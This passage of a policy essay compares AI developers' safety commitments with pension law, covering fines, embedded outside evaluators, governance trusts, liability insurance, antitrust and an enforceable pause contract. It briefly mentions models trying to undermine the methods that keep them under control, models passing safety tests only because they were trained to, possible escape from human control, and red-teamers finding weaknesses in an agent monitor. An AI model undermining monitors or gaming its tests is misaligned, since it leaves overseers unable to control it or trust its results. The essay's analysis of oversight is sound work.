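The table compares the maximum fines with the annualized revenue of Anthropic (about $65 billion) and OpenAI (about $27 billion) in mid-2026.

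| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes | 1 hour |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual revenue (or €15 million, if higher) | 11 days | 11 days |

A company that expects a new model to earn billions of dollars won't delay it to avoid California's $1 million fine. Pension law handles this better by tying the penalty to the size of the broken promise. An employer that misses $100 million in required contributions to its own plan owes a 10 percent tax, or $10 million, and can owe another $100 million if it still doesn't pay. California's fine might matter more for the publicity it brings, or as evidence in a later lawsuit.

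Congress could also override the state laws. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that they should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). That condition matters because a federal law can override state protections without replacing them. ERISA overrode most state laws on employee benefits but did not require retiree health coverage to vest, which left states little room to protect that coverage themselves.

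### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and how much depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, is also describing a service it provides.

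In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

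METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

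Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. METR relies on donors instead, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

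In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

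Anthropic's power to revoke METR's access is the most serious of these problems. METR's public disagreement is some evidence that friendships haven't stopped it from speaking up, but METR would have no legal right to stay if Anthropic asked it to leave. By contrast, ERISA generally requires pension plans with 100 or more members to have an independent audit, so a sponsor can replace its auditor but can't choose to go without one.

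OpenAI's version is narrower. On September 12 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), each working within an agreed scope. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists OpenAI's protocols, which also cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

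Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them under control, and checking whether training encourages this. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

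NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets the weaker promise in the White House accord. OpenAI may still expand the pilot, but after nine weeks it had delivered noticeably less than Altman promised.

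Even limited access can be useful. METR reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Such a test has a clear result, because an attack either gets past the monitor or doesn't.

Claims that a model is safe are much harder to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" such claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because it was trained to pass that test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has complained that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

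Pension auditors had much better tools than AI auditors have, including centuries of data on how long people live, but bad measurement rules still let Bethlehem Steel's failing plan look fairly healthy. Illinois's audits will have a similar weakness if the auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework. But the audits will solve the problem of revocation, because a company covered by the law can't cancel its audit when it expects bad news.

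### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its decisions would not depend only on commercial pressure. Under the design it published in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that gives five trustees with no financial stake in the company the right, in stages, to elect and remove most of its directors. The trust's stated aim is the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

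The trust also has some say over particular decisions. Williams and Freund explain that if Anthropic wants to proceed with a model partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report that justifies it. But the trust's main power is to replace directors, which is a drastic step to take over one footnote in a safety policy. That power didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

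Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. That is reasonable for an untested arrangement, but it means investors could remove the trust if it became too expensive for them.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the foundation that succeeded it still controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, set conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead:

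- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
- The chair of that committee may observe meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

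| | Pension trustee | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Money the employer has paid in | Shares that carry votes | Shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025 |
| Whom it must serve | The plan's members | Humanity in general | The public, through a charitable mission |
| Who can take it to court | Members and the Department of Labor | Anthropic and large, long-standing shareholders | State attorneys general |
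| Main power over the company | Can demand contributions that are due | Elects most directors | Appoints directors and can halt a release |

The foundation is closer to a pension trustee, because it has assets and a legal duty that public officials can enforce. But almost all its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2 percent, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion on its $130 billion stake, leaving less money for its charitable work. ERISA limits how much of an employer's stock its pension plan can hold, partly to avoid this conflict.

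When OpenAI restructured, every member of the foundation's board except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board. Separate legal bodies protect people less when the same individuals run both. Robert Maxwell, for example, controlled both his companies and their pension funds, and he stole from the funds. Nobody has accused OpenAI's directors of anything like that, but for the foundation to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board they also sit on.

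Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial conflicts, but they have no fund to spend on safety if the company stops paying for it. The people entitled to enforce the trust include the investors whose influence it was meant to limit. The public, which both arrangements are supposed to serve, has no obvious way to take either body to court.

### Setting money aside

A developer could set aside money for safety work in advance, as employers do for pensions. Williams and Freund suggested a minimum safety budget for Anthropic. If that budget were only a promise in a policy, it probably wouldn't survive a cash crisis, but money already held in a trust might.

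For example, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue could put 1 percent of it, or $400 million, into a trust each year. The trustees could spend the money only on outside evaluations, security and safety research. If the company ran out of cash two years later, its creditors could not take what the trust still held. The trust could keep funding some safety work even if the company quietly cut its own.

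But a trust protects only the contributions it has already received, as Studebaker's workers found out. Money also can't make up for the time a company loses by keeping a promise to pause. And some safety work depends on the company's own staff and chips, which a trust might not be able to obtain with cash.

A levy on all large developers could also fund independent evaluators. METR relies on donors because payment from the companies it assesses would compromise its independence. A public body could collect premiums, much as the PBGC does, from every developer and pay evaluators itself. Anthropic has set December 15, 2026, as the target date for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

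### Who pays after a disaster?

Pension law can make an entire corporate group liable for a plan's shortfall, but a parent company generally has to own at least 80 percent of the subsidiary to be liable. Applied to AI safety commitments, the same rule would cover Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring. Britain's pension regulator could recover money from the former owner of BHS, who had taken large dividends. OpenAI's investors have mostly been putting money in, and the company has spent much of it on computing power, so there would be less to recover.

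Making investors liable for a developer's disasters would give them a strong reason to ask about safety. But it might leave careful companies without funding, since an investor with a 1 percent stake can do little to control the risk.

Nobody can collect damages from a developer after a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes letting courts award extra damages when a model causes a limited accident that could have been much worse, so that developers also pay for the risk of the larger accident.

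Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a limited accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If the developer pays only after a limited accident, which happens once in a hundred years on average, the extra damages would have to be

$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion.

American courts rarely let punitive damages exceed nine times a victim's actual losses. For an accident that did $100 million in damage, that limit would be $900 million. Weil's plan calls for damages above the limit, so it needs changes in the law. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, because otherwise a small developer could take enormous risks and go bankrupt if an accident happened.

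Compulsory insurance could provide an outside check on AI developers before an accident happens. Insurers might inspect a developer's safeguards, raise its premium or refuse to cover it. Premiums would have to reflect the danger of each company's models. Otherwise careful developers would subsidize careless ones, much as financially healthy employers subsidize weak ones through the PBGC, the federal pension insurer.

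The main objection to relying on insurance is that the largest AI losses would be far more than any insurer could pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2025. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States more than twenty times that much. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen could cost even more.

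Shared liability, as in the nuclear industry, is a partial answer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability and makes them share it. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million in private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety.

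A similar pool for AI might encourage developers to watch their rivals. But it would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool has reactors, and companies might leave the business as other members' risks grew, much as financially strong employers left multiemployer pension plans.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Each developer would pay a fee based on experts' estimates of how much uninsurable risk its models create, and the fees would help fund safety research. The fee could make companies more careful even if the government could never compensate all the victims.

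This is more like a tax on risk than like the PBGC, whose main achievement has been paying people's pensions. It also depends on experts agreeing closely enough to set the fees. If the fees were too low, as premiums for multiemployer plans were for decades, the government would end up subsidizing the risk.

Europe has taken a smaller step with a revised product liability law, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. It lets people injured by defective software, including AI, claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. This should help with ordinary accidents, but people still have no claim if a company breaks a safety commitment without hurting anyone.

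### Rules for every developer at once

The backstops above leave a careful company exposed to competitors that operate without them. Amodei used this argument for new legislation in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic also proposed fines that would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

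In November, Amodei outlined five elements for a law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would slow the use of AI to build better AI. A much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one.
- The government would have the power to pace frontier development, including by stopping dangerous training.

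He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would probably change companies' behavior the most. If each new model takes 120 days to build and immediately starts work on the next, a developer can produce about three a year. A 90-day wait would reduce that to fewer than two. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In this example, that wait would still allow 2.7 models a year.

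Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Rules on audits and evaluators could have this effect because they cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. They could also protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals, particularly those that release their models' weights.

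The charge fits the speed limit less well. A company that had just built a much stronger model would have to wait while its competitors caught up, so the limit would most restrict whichever company was ahead, which is often Anthropic. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, as the state laws do, and by keeping companies from choosing their own auditors. A self-interested proposal can still serve the public, as the UAW's proposal for pension insurance did.

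The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could advance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

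Companies that try to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

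The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. American law generally protects businesses that lobby the government together, and several executives saying similar things in public isn't enough to prove a conspiracy. But a private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

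Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance alone seems sensible for sharing test methods or accident reports. A joint pause would probably need a statute, because it would directly restrict what companies sell.

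The carmakers got around a similar problem because the UAW negotiated comparable pensions at each of them, and antitrust law makes exceptions for collective bargaining. AI developers have no such union, so a government would have to play that role.

### A pause commitment with more behind it

A single company could still make a stronger promise than Anthropic's original one. Suppose a developer earning $40 billion a year promises not to train or release models above a certain danger threshold until it has the right safeguards. It signs a contract with an independent trustee that adds four terms:

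- **Notice.** The company can weaken the promise only 180 days after announcing the change. The old terms continue to cover any model it started training before the notice ran out.
- **Published evidence.** The announcement includes test results, the outside evaluators' opinion and a description of anything left out. The company also reports for another year on whether its models would have crossed the old threshold.
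- **An outside decision-maker.** A panel that the company can't dismiss decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are ready. It also decides whether a rival's behavior justifies an exception.
- **A cost for withdrawal.** The company puts $2.5 billion in a trust. If it breaks the promise or leaves without notice, the trustee gives the money to independent safety research. If it serves out the notice period, it gets the money back, less a smaller fee.

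The rule about models already in training is a form of vesting. It gives the public a commitment that the company can't take back at the last minute, but lets the company change its policy for later models. The money in trust works like the hostages in Williamson's account of long-term bargains, and the trustee has no reason to return it after a breach.

The size of the deposit depends on what a pause would cost. If the next model would raise revenue by 20 percent and half of the increase would be profit, it is worth $4 billion a year, so a six-month pause costs $2 billion. If the panel has an 80 percent chance of catching a breach, the deposit must be at least

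$2 billion / 0.8 = $2.5 billion.

That leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the pause and never return, so the real figure could be much higher. It would also grow with the company, so a deposit set as a percentage of revenue would keep up better than a fixed sum.

| Failure | What the new terms would do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it took effect | Keep the old standard in force for that model |
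| Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026 | Delay the change until August 23 and keep covering models already in training |
| The company and its evaluators disagree about a threshold | Let the panel decide |
| Nobody's tests detect a dangerous ability | Nothing |
| A rival without a similar promise moves ahead | Nothing, unless the panel grants an exception |
| The company is about to go bankrupt | Keep the deposit from creditors, but perhaps not prevent a breach |
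| A government orders the company to drop a safeguard | Very little |

The new terms work best when a company wants to drop a commitment because it has become inconvenient. Under them, Anthropic could still have abandoned its promise in 2026, but it would have had to defend the decision for six months while the old rules applied. A panel with the power to act would also have received METR's view that some models might have crossed a warning threshold. At present, Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes its disagreement.

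The panel would face the same uncertain science as everyone else. It might stop a harmless model because three members were cautious, or approve a dangerous one because three members hoped to work in the industry. The company could not overrule either mistake, because the decision would no longer belong to it. A right to a second review within 30 days would help with obvious errors.

The deposit would be a weaker deterrent for a company in financial distress. A healthy company would probably not give up $2.5 billion to release a model a few months early. But if a company will fail without a new model, its managers may see the deposit as lost either way. Creditors might even support a breach if it gave them a better chance of being repaid. The trust could still pay for safety research after the company collapsed, but the dangerous model would already exist.

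The biggest difficulty is getting a company to sign. Its competitors would gain from every pause, and its shareholders would ask why it had tied up so much money. Companies that already planned to behave well would expect to lose the least by signing, so the most careless developers would be the least likely to sign. Customers could help by paying more to suppliers that sign, and governments could make signing a condition of large public contracts.

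Congress could also require the same terms from every large developer. This would protect careful American companies from careless domestic competitors, but a Chinese developer could continue its work while American companies paused.
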